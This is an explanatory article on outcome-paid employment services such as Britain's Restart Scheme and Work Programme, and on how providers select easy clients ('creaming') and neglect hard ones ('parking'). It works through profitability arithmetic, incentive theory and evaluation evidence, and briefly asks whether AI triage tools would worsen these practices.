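# AI in outcome-paid employment services and the selection of easy clients

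## How outcome-paid employment services work, and what creaming and parking are

In outcome-paid employment services, a government pays outside organisations to help unemployed people into work, and part of the payment depends on the jobs those people get. The public body that buys the service and writes the contract is the commissioner. The company, charity or public body that does the work is the provider, and the unemployed people the commissioner refers to it are its clients. Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and parts of the United States have all run such programmes, some for decades. Their best-known weakness is that a provider can often earn more by concentrating on people who are easy to place. Software that ranks clients or matches them to jobs can help a provider identify those people.

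### One client's route through the Restart Scheme

The Restart Scheme, which covers England and Wales, shows how these parts work together. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) launched it in June 2021 for people who were long-term unemployed after the pandemic. Morgan (2026), a manager at one of the providers, writes in *Five years, thousands of stories* that more than a million people have been referred since then. DWP later extended the scheme, so that referrals ran to June 2026 and the last clients finish in August 2027.

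When a woman has claimed Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, for six months and must look for work as a condition of it, the benefit system flags her as eligible for the Restart scheme. Her adviser at the public jobcentre, the "work coach", then decides whether the scheme suits her. The National Audit Office's *The Restart scheme for long-term unemployed people* (2022), a review by the UK's public spending watchdog, found that work coaches had judged only 43% of flagged people suitable by October 2022. If the work coach judges her suitable, they phone the provider while she is in the room. Someone there, often in a call centre, takes her details and books a first meeting, which DWP wants within 15 working days and at most 30. She counts as having started only when she attends that meeting.

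Within eight weeks of the referral, the provider should have identified what is keeping her from getting a job (debt, housing, travel, literacy, a criminal record) and agreed an action plan with her. She then talks to her provider's adviser every fortnight for twelve months, face to face at least every four weeks. The provider largely decides how the adviser uses that time, such as for interview practice, a computer course, an English class, a referral for mental health support or money for work equipment. She also keeps seeing her work coach every fortnight. The National Audit Office pointed out that DWP may therefore pay a provider for a job that DWP's own jobcentre staff helped her find.

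Suppose she starts work in month five. The provider gets no outcome payment until her total earnings reach the equivalent of 16 hours a week for 26 weeks at the National Living Wage, which must happen within 18 months of her joining the scheme, according to DWP's *Restart Scheme statistics to April 2025* (2025). Six months of self-employment also counts. *Paying for results*, Langenbucher and Vodopivec's survey of these contracts for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), with details up to 2021, puts the threshold for most clients in December 2021 at £3,707, or 416 hours at £8.91. Payroll data from the tax authority trigger the payment automatically. If she does neither, the provider gets no outcome payment for her, however much or little it did.

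### What the commissioner pays for, and why

That last sum is an outcome payment, which a provider receives only when a client starts or keeps a job that meets the contract's definition. Most contracts also include a service fee, which a provider receives for each client on its caseload, whatever the result. Under jobactive, the Australian programme that began in 2015, the service fee ranged from AUD 270 to AUD 472 per client every six months, and providers received outcome payments once a client had been in work for 4, 12 and 26 weeks.

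Restart's service fee is, unusually, a fixed sum for the whole contract, originally 30% of the expected value, and does not vary with the number of clients. An extra client therefore brings the provider no additional service fee, only the prospect of an outcome payment. When referrals fell far short of plan, DWP renegotiated the contracts and the outcome-paid share fell to 56% on average, but DWP's *Restart Scheme extension qualitative research* (2026) records a return to 70% for results and 30% fixed.

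Commissioners can also divide clients into price groups, paying the same amount for every client in a group but more for some groups than for others. In Australian cities in 2021, a client in the easiest jobactive stream who had been out of work for less than two years could bring in AUD 1,671 in outcome payments. One in the hardest stream, out of work for five years or more, could bring in AUD 11,858. Britain's Work Programme, Restart's larger predecessor, had nine price groups, which DWP defined mainly by age and type of benefit. Restart has no price groups, so it pays providers the same amount for a client who needs a new CV as for one who cannot read.

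In many of these contracts, the commissioner specifies the result but few or none of the steps, an approach the trade calls the "black box". Langenbucher and Vodopivec report that the British government chose this approach for the Work Programme because it thought providers were best placed to know what works. The government set no minimum service of its own and held providers only to the minimums they had written into their bids.

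Cost was one of the main reasons governments bought help this way. Comparisons from before and after Australia's full outsourcing suggest that the cost of each job outcome halved, though Langenbucher and Vodopivec caution that such comparisons are difficult there. In the Netherlands, however, services that clients bought with vouchers cost 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as traditional ones, and were cheaper per placement only for people on disability benefits. Payment by results still passes some of the risk to the provider. When Restart's expected client numbers roughly halved, DWP's expected bill fell from £2.58 billion to £1.71 billion before any renegotiation.

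Weak control over quality was another reason. An official can count meetings but cannot easily tell whether they were useful, and paying when a client finds a job seems to remove the need to find out. Commissioners also hoped for innovation. Sweden's 2014 programme officially aimed to find new methods and draw on providers' knowledge of particular industries. But a provider that is free to design any service for a client can also offer almost none, and a commissioner who no longer checks what providers do will not see the difference.

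### From performance standards to payment by results

The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, whose programme began operating in 1983, set minimum performance standards for federally funded employment services, and individual states later built outcome-paid contracts on these. From 1997, Wisconsin let outside contractors run its main cash-assistance programme, and under the early contracts they kept part of whatever the state saved as their caseloads shrank. This rewarded them for getting people off benefits whether or not those people found work, and the state has since shifted the emphasis to lasting jobs.

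Australia contracted out counselling for the long-term unemployed in 1994 and replaced its public employment service with 306 outside providers in 1998. Governments rebuilt the system in 2009, 2015 and 2022, and only 44 providers remained by the 2015 round. In the Netherlands, the number of providers grew. The country moved its retraining and job-placement programmes out of the public service in 2002 and obliged municipalities to outsource theirs in 2004, with 40% to 50% of the price typically depending on results. Clients could take a voucher to a provider of their choice. The largest purchaser had fewer than 100 contractors in 2003 and 1,960 by 2007, about 1,500 of them one-person firms.

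Britain had used performance-based contracts since the late 1980s, but the Work Programme, which ran from June 2011 to March 2017, took the idea furthest. It initially paid providers a service fee of £300 to £600 per client, but cut the fee each year and abolished it from the fourth year, after which providers were paid only for results. Jobcentres referred 1.95 million people, of whom 32% reached a job outcome. After a 2014 National Audit Office report found evidence of creaming and parking on the Work Programme, DWP partly moved away from this model when it designed Restart, bringing back a fixed fee and adding nine customer service standards, such as the fortnightly contact.

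Sweden started later and more cautiously. In 2007 it ran a randomised trial in which some hard-to-place jobseekers were offered a private provider and others stayed with the public service. Private providers produced no clear gain overall, though immigrants did better with them. Because the trial was small and only 28% of those offered a private provider accepted, it could have detected only very large effects. National programmes followed in 2014 and 2020. The second tied more of the payment to results, with prices that vary by how employable the client is.

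### Creaming and parking

Creaming means favouring clients who are likely to trigger an outcome payment, either at intake or in the support they get. Parking means giving little or no help to enrolled clients who are unlikely to trigger one. The two usually occur together because time an adviser spends on one client is unavailable to others. But a provider could neglect its hardest cases and treat everyone else alike, or give everyone a decent service and the easiest clients extra help.

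People in the field use these terms more loosely than this. The National Audit Office writes in one place of providers who "creamed" profit from people who found work without help, and in another uses "cream and park" for providers that concentrate on the easier clients. The profit in the first case is a windfall, which a provider can collect without favouring anyone, because some of its clients would have found jobs anyway and the contract pays for those jobs too. It becomes creaming when the provider starts to steer places or effort towards such people.

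Creaming at intake happens before a client joins a provider's caseload, and the room for it depends on who controls entry. In New Zealand's service for disabled people and people with health conditions, providers find their own clients and also decide which of three support levels, each with a different price, a client falls into. The OECD's *Creating a competitive market for employment services in Sweden* (2022) describes reform plans that forbid providers to refuse clients. On Restart, the work coach chooses the clients, which removes most of the room for creaming. Some remains because clients must attend a first meeting to start, and a provider can chase some absentees harder than others. Some providers also told the National Audit Office that people whom a provider had earlier rejected were coming back as new referrals. By April 2025, 86% of the people referred had started. The rest include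 people who found work first, so the figure alone is not evidence of creaming.

Creaming in the support clients receive is harder to see. For example, two clients on the same register may both have a fortnightly call on file, but the adviser spends one client's call ringing employers and ends the other's after four minutes. An auditor who checks only that the calls took place will find no difference between the two cases.

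Unequal help is not wrong in itself. A provider may reasonably give more help to clients with greater need or to those who would benefit most, and a commissioner may ask it to, though these two principles can conflict. Creaming differs from both because it favours clients who are likely to bring in a payment. Giving a client little help is not always parking either, since someone with a job offer for Monday needs little.

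The reason for a choice is rarely recorded, though, and the same pattern of help could come from either prioritising by benefit or parking. The 43 jobcentre and provider staff interviewed for DWP's 2026 research tended to think Restart worked better for people already close to work than for clients with health conditions or poor English. If they are right, moving effort away from those clients could be a sensible way to prioritise by benefit. But staff would form the same impression if providers had already been parking them.

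### Job chance and added value

A client's job chance is the probability that they find lasting work without the provider's help. Added value is how much the provider's help raises that probability. The sum of the two is the probability that the client finds lasting work while on the programme.

Suppose one provider has 100 recently redundant bookkeepers, and its help raises each one's chance of finding a job from 50% to 52%. A second provider has 100 people who have been out of work for four years, and its help raises each one's chance from 10% to 20%.

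| | Job chance | Added value | Clients in work | Jobs the help caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bookkeepers | 50% | 2 points | 52 | 2 |
| 100 long-term unemployed | 10% | 10 points | 20 | 10 |

A placement metric is the number or rate of clients placed in jobs, regardless of their job chance. The first provider scores far better on it, 52% against 20%, and at a flat price it also collects 52 outcome payments to the second's 20. Yet the second provider caused five times as many jobs. A manager could raise the metric by helping people better or by replacing long-term unemployed clients with bookkeepers, and the metric would not show which had happened.

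The same arithmetic applies to real programmes such as Restart, whose winning bidders undertook to get 34% of clients to a job outcome. The National Audit Office reports that DWP estimated about 28% would have got there anyway, which leaves an added value of six percentage points. At the planned cost of £1,800 per client, that is about £5,300 for each job outcome and £30,000 for each job outcome that would not otherwise have happened. The six points are a projection from the Work Programme's evaluation, not a measurement of Restart. When DWP opened the scheme to people closer to work, it raised the expected rate to 36% and its estimate of what would have happened anyway to 30%, so the expected added value stayed at six points.

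Job outcome rates also depend on the economy. Half of the clients who started in July 2021 reached a job outcome, against an expected 29%, and the National Audit Office attributed this early success largely to low unemployment and plentiful vacancies. By April 2025, in a weaker labour market, the scheme's total job outcomes were at 88% of the expected number. DWP warns against treating such rates as a measure of the scheme's effectiveness.

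Commissioners can estimate a client's job chance statistically from past records. An official score is an estimate made this way by the commissioner, not the provider. Australia has long used one based on 18 factors, including age, work history and access to transport. Sweden used one to decide whom to refer to its 2020 programme. Added value is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same client both with and without help. Estimating it requires a comparison group, which few contracts have.

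A triage tool is software that scores or ranks clients to decide who gets which support. A job-matching tool is software that suggests vacancies to clients, or clients to employers. A provider could use either to find the clients for whom its help would make the most difference, or to find those most likely to earn it an outcome payment and leave the others waiting. The question for a government buyer or auditor is whether such AI tools would make creaming and parking worse under an outcome-paid contract, and which choices about pricing, measurement and audit could prevent that.

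## Working out which clients a contract makes profitable

A commissioner can work out which clients a draft contract would make profitable before signing it. The commissioner needs the draft's prices, a few typical clients, and rough estimates of each client's chance of getting a job and the value the service would add. The provider will have to decide whether to take on each client and, if so, whether to give them more than the minimum service, and these two decisions need different calculations.

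Helping a client pays when:

outcome payment × added value > cost of the help

Job chance does not appear in this effort condition, because the provider collects the payment for a job the client would have found alone whether it helps or not. Having a client on the books pays when:

service fee + outcome payment × job chance > minimum cost of serving the client

The minimum cost in this intake condition is what the provider must spend on every client, for example on the first meeting and regular calls. If helping the client is also profitable, that profit is additional.

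### Anna, Ben and Cara

Suppose a contract pays £4,000 for each job outcome, and the provider can offer each client ten hours of an adviser's time for £400. Anna lost her job last month and has a good work record. Ben has been out of work for a year and has never had a proper CV. Cara has not worked for six years and has a health condition.

| | Job chance | Added value | Expected income without help | Extra income from help | Profit on the help |
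|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% | 5 points | £2,400 | £200 | −£200 |
| Ben | 30% | 15 points | £1,200 | £600 | £200 |
| Cara | 8% | 6 points | £320 | £240 | −£160 |

The provider profits only from helping Ben. An hour of help costs £40, which is 1% of the outcome payment, so it pays for itself only if it raises the client's chance of a job by at least one percentage point. An hour raises Ben's chance by 1.5 points, Cara's by 0.6 and Anna's by 0.5. To break even, the provider would need an outcome payment of about £6,670 for Cara and £8,000 for Anna.

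Even then Cara might wait, because providers seldom have hours to spare. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *A Formal Model of a Performance Incentive System*, modelled a training centre that chooses how many people to serve, which people, and how much to spend on each. When its budget is tight, the centre spends less on each person because the money has other uses. At a payment of £7,000, an adviser with only ten free hours would give them to Ben, who would bring in an extra £1,050, compared with £420 for Cara.

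The order of clients changes at intake. With no help, Anna brings in an expected £2,400, twice as much as Ben and more than seven times as much as Cara. A provider with any influence over who joins will want Anna most, but once she has joined it will do as little for her as the contract allows. Because it selects clients by their chance of getting a job and directs effort by how much value its help adds, it may favour different clients at each stage.

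Strictly, a provider wants to take on clients who are likely to get a job with its help, and Heckman and colleagues define creaming as selecting clients on that basis. They add that in the US programme they studied, most of the variation between clients came from differences in how they would have done without the programme, so picking people by their chance of finding a job unaided gives much the same list.

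*Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) reports a result that fits Anna's case. In a French experiment, about 44,000 jobseekers were randomly assigned to compare private firms with a public programme of the same intensity. The private firms did significantly worse with the most employable clients. The paper tentatively suggests that the firms' counsellors gave these clients less support because they expected them to find work anyway.

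Ten hours of help for Cara produce 0.06 of a job, or one job for every £6,670 spent. If the commissioner values an extra job for her at more than that, the contract is failing her. But raising the outcome payment to £7,000 for everyone would be a very expensive remedy. It would raise the commissioner's expected payments for the three clients from £4,520 to £8,330, and the additional £3,810 would buy 0.06 of a job, or £63,500 for each extra job. Nearly all of the additional money would go on jobs that Anna and Ben would have got under the old price, so there is a case for paying more only for clients like Cara, if the commissioner can identify them.

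Clients also differ in what they cost to serve. Cara may need an interpreter or home visits, which can make her unprofitable even at a generous price. Swedish personal assistance for disabled people has no outcome payments, but it shows who ends up with such clients. *Multiple Pricing for Personal Assistance Services* (Andersson, Ellegård and colleagues, 2021) describes how every provider receives the same hourly rate, 304 kronor in 2020. Private firms may refuse a user, but municipalities may not. The firms' average staff costs are below the rate and the municipalities' are above it, which suggests that the firms avoid the costliest users. The public then pays for both the firms' margins on cheap users and the municipalities' losses on expensive ones. A commissioner testing a contract that allows refusals should therefore include the cost to whoever has to serve Cara instead.

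### Changing the terms

If the minimum service costs £500 a client and there is no service fee, the provider loses £180 by enrolling Cara, so it has a reason not to enrol her. A £300 fee turns that loss into a £120 profit. But the fee doesn't change the effort condition, so the provider now gains by enrolling Cara and giving her only the minimum service.

The problem gets worse if the commissioner funds the fee by cutting the outcome payment. Say it pays £690 for each client and £2,500 for each job. Its expected bill for the three clients is still £4,520. All three are now profitable to enrol, but helping Ben brings in £375 and costs £400, so the provider helps nobody. Behaghel and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which a large outcome payment gives providers a reason to cream and a large fixed payment gives them a reason to enrol anyone and park them. The French contracts paid 30%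 on enrolment, at least €900 a head. The researchers believe the main reason was that Unédic, the unemployment benefits body that let the contracts, wanted to create a private market, and firms would not enter it without some assurance that they would cover their start-up costs. The private firms enrolled 40% of the people assigned to them, against 32% in the public programme. This is consistent with a large fee, although differences in who enrolled did not explain the firms' weaker results.

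The effect of the fee also depends on its form. A fixed sum for the whole contract, like Restart's, does not change whether taking on one more client is profitable.

#### Low bids

Where providers compete on price, the winning bid may be well below the payment the commissioner intended. Helping Ben becomes unprofitable once the payment falls below about £2,670, a discount of a third. With subcontracting, a smaller discount can have the same effect. If the main contractor bids £3,200 and keeps a fifth, the subcontractor that employs the advisers receives £2,560, and helping Ben earns it £384, less than the help costs. The commissioner should therefore run the test on the amount that reaches the organisation doing the work.

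Rees, Whitworth and Carter (2014), in *Support for All in the UK Work Programme?*, interviewed main contractors and subcontractors in two areas and found a widespread view that the programme had too little money in it. They attribute the shortage to discounted bids, a weaker economy than planners expected and smaller caseloads in some price groups. In the example, a weak economy has much the same effect as a low bid. If it cuts Ben's added value from 15 points to 10, the contractor only breaks even by helping him. Bidders who fear this will want a higher price for taking the risk, and an OECD paper, *Raising the bar*, argues that forward guidance and provisions for contingencies can lower that price. Australia avoids the problem of low bids by not using cost as a selection criterion, according to Langenbucher and Vodopivec.

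#### Ambitious targets

Commissioners often also set a minimum placement rate and threaten to end the contract if the provider misses it. This changes the value of each client, because anyone whose chance of placement is below the target makes it harder to meet. With a 40% target, Ben makes it harder if the provider leaves him alone (30%) and easier if it helps him (45%). With a 50% target, he makes it harder either way. A commissioner that raised the target from 40% to 50% to get more effort from the provider could therefore give it a reason to avoid Ben, the client it can help most.

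Under a single threshold, a provider also gains nothing from placing another client in work once it has met the target or is certain to miss it. Heckman and colleagues point out that a centre with some control over when clients leave the programme will hold likely successes over to the next period once it has met its target, and will have likely failures leave in a year when it is already certain to miss.

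#### Payment after six months in work

Job chance and added value have to be calculated for the event that triggers payment. Suppose ten hours of help raise Ben's chance of starting a job by 15 points, but only 60% of such jobs last six months. If the contract pays at six months, his added value is 9 points, worth £360, which is less than the help costs unless the provider uses some of those hours to keep him in the job. Commissioners want providers to do this, but paying at six months also makes clients with unstable health or childcare less attractive and delays the provider's income.

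The Work Programme put about 65% of the potential payment on lasting jobs, 25% on the move into work and 10% on joining. Its predecessor, the Flexible New Deal, had put roughly 40% on joining and 30% on each of the other two. One subcontractor told Rees and colleagues that it made financial sense to move job-ready clients through quickly to keep money coming in. The effort condition leaves out the timing of payment. Ten hours might add only five percentage points to Anna's chance of a job, but if they also bring the payment for her forward by two months, a provider short of cash may think them worthwhile.

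Providers have little reason to consider what happens to a client after the payment date, wherever the commissioner sets it. In the model by Heckman and colleagues, a centre has less reason to take someone who wants a two-year course and more reason to take someone who will find a good job a week or two sooner with its help. When the Dutch benefit administration moved some contracts from partial to full payment by results, placements rose by 2.1 percentage points. Koning and Heinrich (2013), in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*, found that the rise was entirely in jobs with contracts of six to twelve months. Under jobactive, which paid as early as four weeks into a job, a provider could claim the four-week payment up to four times a year for the same person. For the easiest clients in cities, four such payments came to AUD 1,725, slightly more than the AUD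 1,671 for one job lasting 26 weeks.

### Staff bonuses and the theory of several tasks

An adviser responds to her own incentives, which can differ from those the commissioner sets for the provider. Suppose she earns a salary plus £100 for every client on her caseload who reaches a job outcome. Her expected bonus is £60 for Anna and £8 for Cara before she has helped either of them, so advisers will compete for people like Anna whenever new referrals arrive. An hour with Ben adds £1.50 to her expected bonus, and an hour with Cara adds 60p. If she earned only a salary, she would lose nothing by seeing Cara, and her manager could ask her to.

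Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) sets out the general theory. In its model, a worker divides limited attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, a teacher with a bonus for pupils' test scores may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear speech. The more attention the worker gives to one task, the harder it becomes to attend to another. The worker moves hours to whichever task pays most for the next hour. The employer cannot pay for a task it cannot measure, so any reward for the measured task draws attention away from the unmeasured one.

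The best reward for the measured task is therefore lower than the task's full value. Leaving risk aside, their result comes to:

reward per hour = value of an hour on the measured task − (hours it displaces × value of an hour on the unmeasured task)

Suppose an hour spent getting clients into jobs is worth £60 to the commissioner, an hour spent on longer-term problems such as debt or literacy is worth £50, and each extra hour on jobs displaces 0.8 of an hour on those problems. The best reward for an hour on jobs is then £60 − £40, or £20. If each hour displaced 1.2 hours, the best reward would be zero. Risk lowers the reward further, because workers need compensation when their pay depends partly on luck. If the two kinds of work support each other, the best reward is higher than £60.

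Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage beats every bonus, even if the worker does not mind risk, when the unmeasured task is essential and the worker will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Any bonus would lead the worker to spend every hour on the measured task. A worker on a fixed wage does not care how the hours are divided between tasks and will follow instructions.

In employment services, each client works like a separate task, and the reward for an hour's help is the outcome payment multiplied by how much that hour raises the client's chance of achieving the outcome. Help that produces results only after the contract stops measuring them is an unmeasured task. The argument for fixed pay applies more easily to advisers than to providers, because a salaried adviser may well work hard without a bonus, but a company paid only fixed fees can raise its profit by hiring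 fewer advisers.

Other remedies in the theory are for the employer to restrict competing activities by rule, or to split the work so that one person does the measurable tasks and another does the rest. A provider could, for example, pay bonuses to the staff who find vacancies and plain salaries to the advisers who work with people like Cara. The Dutch benefit administration made a similar division between contracts, using full payment by results mainly for groups with good prospects and never for the group of unemployed people with poor prospects.

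Creaming can be unfair without reducing the number of jobs a programme causes. In the model by Heckman and colleagues, if help adds the same amount for everyone and rewards push a centre towards the people with the best prospects, the centre causes as many jobs as before, but those with the worst prospects get nothing. Creaming loses the most jobs when the people with the best prospects gain least from help, as Anna does compared with Ben. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) estimated that the efficiency gains or losses from creaming in the US programme of the 1980s and 1990s were small. They also found that the short-run measures in use had a weak, and sometimes perverse, relation to clients' long-run gains.

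### Where providers depart from the arithmetic

Both conditions assume that the provider cares only about money. Many advisers would rather help whoever is worst off, an attitude that Heckman and colleagues call the "social worker mentality". Without outcome payments, these advisers would start with Cara. A contract that drew them to Ben would produce more jobs from the same hours, so outcome payments can improve results even while they distort advisers' choices. Professional motives can also limit parking, though it is hard to say how much. One Work Programme provider told Rees and colleagues that it was uncomfortable about the parking among its own clients but had targets to meet.

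Reputation can strengthen a weak cash incentive. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) conclude that small budget awards mattered to agencies in the US programme because of the recognition that came with them. Whether this helps Cara depends on how providers earn their reputation. Australia's Star Ratings, which guided clients' choice of provider, adjusted placement results for client characteristics and local labour markets, so providers got less credit for a caseload of Annas. A league table of raw placement rates would reward providers for choosing Annas.

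The hope of another contract works in a similar way. Past performance counted for 30% of the marks when Australia awarded its jobactive contracts. Dutch providers could send any number of clients back to the benefit administration as unsuitable, yet they returned only 1% to 3% of them. Koning and Heinrich think one reason was that providers knew a high return rate would hurt their chances of future work. But a provider that keeps Cara and ignores her runs much less risk of losing the next contract, because a commissioner can see returned clients more easily than ignored ones.

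The most problematic assumption is that the provider knows each client's added value. Heckman and colleagues review evidence that caseworkers in a US training programme for people on welfare predicted clients' later outcomes reasonably well but the programme's effect on them badly. Swiss caseworkers did no better at predicting effects. A provider that can't predict added value may use each client's chance of getting a job as a stand-in, unless a predictive tool gives it something better. In the example, it would then spend its ten hours on Anna and lose £200, when it could have made £200 on Ben.

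Some Work Programme providers seem to have done roughly this. One subcontractor said advisers rated clients red, amber or green at the first assessment, according to how soon they were likely to start a job. Greens came in once or twice a week and ambers at least once a fortnight, while a red might get a monthly phone call. If greens are people like Anna, the effort condition does not explain this pattern, but it might arise because providers are under pressure to get paid quickly or don't know how much value their help adds.

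Some parking happens without any incentive. Another provider told Rees and colleagues that a main contractor's advisers, who had large caseloads, were holding on to clients with addictions or mental health problems when they could have referred them to a specialist. The provider sent its own staff to work beside those advisers and remind them to make the referrals.

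## Checking whether providers select clients: what evaluations found

The effort and intake conditions predict which clients a provider would favour if it cared only about money and knew how much its help was worth. To find out whether providers behave this way, researchers have interviewed their staff, compared outcome rates across types of client, modelled survey data, and studied what happened when a contract changed or a programme closed. In Norway, a computer randomly assigned clients to providers on different payment terms. The results seem to conflict. British interviewers heard of creaming and parking from many providers, while the Norwegian trial found nearly the same employment rates under both kinds of contract.

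### The Work Programme's nine prices

Work Programme providers had little chance to select easy clients at intake. Each client a jobcentre referred went at random to one of the two or three main contractors in the area. Kay and Marlow (2020) report in *The Work Programme*, a DWP study, that 98% of the people referred had a recorded start. If providers did select, they mostly did so afterwards, through how they divided advisers' time among clients.

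DWP's main defence against the selection of easy clients was to pay more for those it expected to be harder to place. It sorted clients into nine price groups and later split one to make ten. The largest group was older jobseekers, with 42% of referrals. Others covered jobseekers under 25, people who claimed Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) because of a health condition, people who had come off the older Incapacity Benefit, people leaving prison, and some whom jobcentres could refer early. According to Rees and colleagues, the most a provider could earn from one client ranged from £3,810 for a jobseeker under 25 to £13,720 for an ESA claimant who had previously been on Incapacity Benefit.

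DWP grouped clients by benefit type because it wanted a simple grouping. Carter and Whitworth (2015), in *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes*, quote the minister responsible, Chris Grayling, telling MPs that variation within each group was "inevitable" but that a broad average gave providers a sensible basis to work with. Whether it did depends on how much clients within each group varied and how providers responded to that variation.

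#### Interviews

Rees and colleagues interviewed eight people who knew the industry well, then four main contractors and 14 subcontractors in two contrasting parts of England, and held two focus groups. They found that main contractors tended to ignore DWP's price groups when organising their work and sort clients by their own assessments, such as the red, amber and green ratings. Providers thought benefit type was a poor guide to how close someone was to a job. One described a man on ordinary jobseeker's benefit who carried a mirror in his pocket to ward off evil spirits. Main contractors also met clients whose time on Incapacity Benefit put them in a high price group but who needed little help. Such clients are the most profitable because they combine a high price with a high chance of finding a job.

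One subcontractor disputed the charge of parking, saying that clients with a drug or alcohol problem could seem neglected from outside while a specialist service was treating them, because advisers could do little until the treatment had worked.

Interviews like these can uncover practices that no dataset records, and the reasons for them, but they cannot show how many clients a practice affects or how many jobs are lost because of it. The account of reds getting a monthly phone call came from a specialist subcontractor. Such specialists got work only when another provider sent them a client, so they had their own reason to complain that others were holding clients back.

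Still, evaluators commissioned by DWP heard much the same. In *Work Programme evaluation*, Newton, Meager and colleagues (2012) concluded from the first phase of their research that "providers are engaging in creaming and parking, despite the differential payments regime".

#### Outcome rates

Rees and colleagues also used DWP's published figures for the programme's first 27 months, in which just under 15% of referrals led to a job outcome. The rate was markedly higher in two price groups and markedly lower in several others. The researchers reason that the rates would have been roughly equal if the prices had evened out providers' incentives.

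That inference is weak. DWP set a higher price for some groups because they were less likely to find work, and a higher price can make it worthwhile for a provider to help these clients without making them as likely as others to get a job. If the commissioner paid enough for Cara to get ten hours of help, her chance of a job would rise from 8% to 14%, still far below Anna's 60%. Providers were also paid after three months in work for some groups and after six for others, so a lower rate in one group might only reflect the longer requirement.

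Comparisons within a price group avoid the second problem, because the same test and price apply to everyone in the group. Rees and colleagues compared clients within the three largest groups, which held about 80% of referrals, and found lower outcome rates for disabled clients in all three. Disabled clients also did worse than others in each of the 40 contracts. Younger lone parents usually did worse than other young clients, but older lone parents tended to do slightly better than others their age.

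Rees and colleagues think the consistency across 40 contracts supports the idea that providers' strategies were involved, though they accept that the data do not prove it. Disabled people would be less likely to find work in all 40 contracts even if every provider had treated every client alike. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would need to know what share of disabled clients would have found work without help, and the published rates do not include this.

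#### Predicted job chances

Carter and Whitworth tried to measure how strong the incentive was. From Understanding Society, a large British household survey, they identified 933 people who would have fallen into one of four price groups, which together accounted for about 90% of referrals. Of the 528 they could follow a year later, 18% had worked enough that a job outcome payment would have been triggered. They then used a statistical model to predict this outcome from each person's characteristics, and ranked the 528 from most to least likely to reach it.

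About 37% of clients in the top tenth reached lasting work, compared with fewer than 2% in the bottom tenth. A model that used only the price groups predicted almost nothing, because nearly all the variation was between people in the same group. At a single price of £3,810, expected payments would be about £1,410 for a client in the top tenth and at most £76 for one in the bottom tenth.

The sample was small, with about 53 people in each tenth, so 37% is roughly 20 people and under 2% is at most one. The researchers also seem to have tested the model on the same people they built it from, which usually makes the spread look wider than it would be for new clients. But even if the true figures were 30% and 5%, the gap within one price group would still be large.

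This method measures providers' incentive to select clients, not whether they do so. Carter and Whitworth expect providers to favour people at the top of the ranking ("creaming") and neglect those at the bottom ("parking"). But the survey could not show how much help would improve each person's chances of finding work, which determines where a provider's effort is profitable. Further help may make no difference to someone in the top tenth.

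### What the government's evaluations of the Work Programme add

DWP's *Work Programme evaluation* (2014) combined research with providers in 2013 and 2014 with three annual provider surveys. In a written question the next month, an MP said the evaluation had found that differential pricing had "little impact in driving provider behaviour" in how providers grouped clients and prioritised support. The employment minister replied that DWP had designed the prices to reflect the different levels of investment that claimants require (McVey, 2015, *Work Programme*).

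Prices that differed by a factor of 3.6 had little effect, even though the highest price should have made providers keen to help the clients it covered. At £13,720, ten hours of help costing £400 pays for itself if it raises the client's chance of an outcome by three percentage points. But providers received the full £13,720 only if the client stayed in work for a long time, and winning bidders had often discounted their prices. Some providers may also have believed that their help would add less than three points for people who had spent years on Incapacity Benefit. The price was too low if they were right, but otherwise a higher price would have paid them for overcoming their own pessimism.

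Kay and Marlow summarise earlier official survey research in which most clients thought the support adequate, but disabled people and the highly qualified were significantly more likely to feel they had not had enough. Providers sent few clients to specialist help for problems such as poor health, housing or caring duties. This is consistent with parking, but clients with health conditions were less likely than others to want more meetings. They wanted help with their condition, which an ordinary adviser could not give. Surveys can show which clients feel neglected, but a dissatisfied client may have had as many hours of support as a satisfied one.

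#### The 2020 impact estimate

For nine years after the Work Programme began, DWP published no estimate of how many jobs it had caused. The programme had started everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group until it closed. People who reached 12 months on benefit by the end of March 2017 could join, but those who reached it after that could not. Kay and Marlow compared people who became eligible from January to March with those who would have become eligible from April to June. They studied only the largest price group, jobseekers aged 25 and over.

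Only 38% of the eligible group took part, because work coaches did not refer everyone. Comparing participants alone with the later group would have mixed the programme's effect with the effect of the work coaches' choices. Kay and Marlow therefore compared everyone eligible in each period, whether or not they joined (an intention-to-treat comparison). Over two years, the earlier group spent an average of 17 more days in work and 26 fewer on benefit. If all of the difference came from the 38% who took part, the average gain per participant is 17 ÷ 0.38, or about 45 days in work. Using unrounded figures, Kay and Marlow report 46 more days in work and 70 fewer on benefit.

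Forty-six days is about 6% of the two years. The labour market was improving over the period, and differences between other pairs of neighbouring quarters suggest a range of 30 to 63 days. The study estimated that each £1 spent returned £1.50 to the public finances within two years. This is a good result for a programme of this kind, but it applies to the last months of the scheme, when caseloads were much smaller than in 2012.

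An average gain of 46 days leaves open whether providers selected clients, because the average would be the same if every client gained 46 days or if half gained 92 and the rest gained nothing. The estimate also excludes the ESA groups, where the interviews suggested parking was most common. Kay and Marlow mention the evidence that providers gave less attention to people further from work and say that future programmes need to address this better.

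Random allocation of clients between contractors made another check possible. Two firms in the same area should have had near-identical mixes of clients, so a gap in their results should reflect what the firms did. DWP's *The Work Programme* (2016) examined factors associated with such differences in effectiveness. A commissioner could also use random allocation to look for parking, by checking whether the firm with the better overall rate also did better with its hardest clients. The comparison cannot reveal a practice that both firms share, because it measures each firm only against the other.

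### Restart

The Learning and Work Institute and the polling firm Ipsos carried out the main study of Restart, DWP's *The Evaluation of the Restart Scheme* (2024). They surveyed 5,285 clients in spring 2022. In early 2023 they surveyed 3,063 clients, about half of them for the second time, and 635 people who never started after a jobcentre referred them. They also did 346 interviews in 12 areas and watched providers at work.

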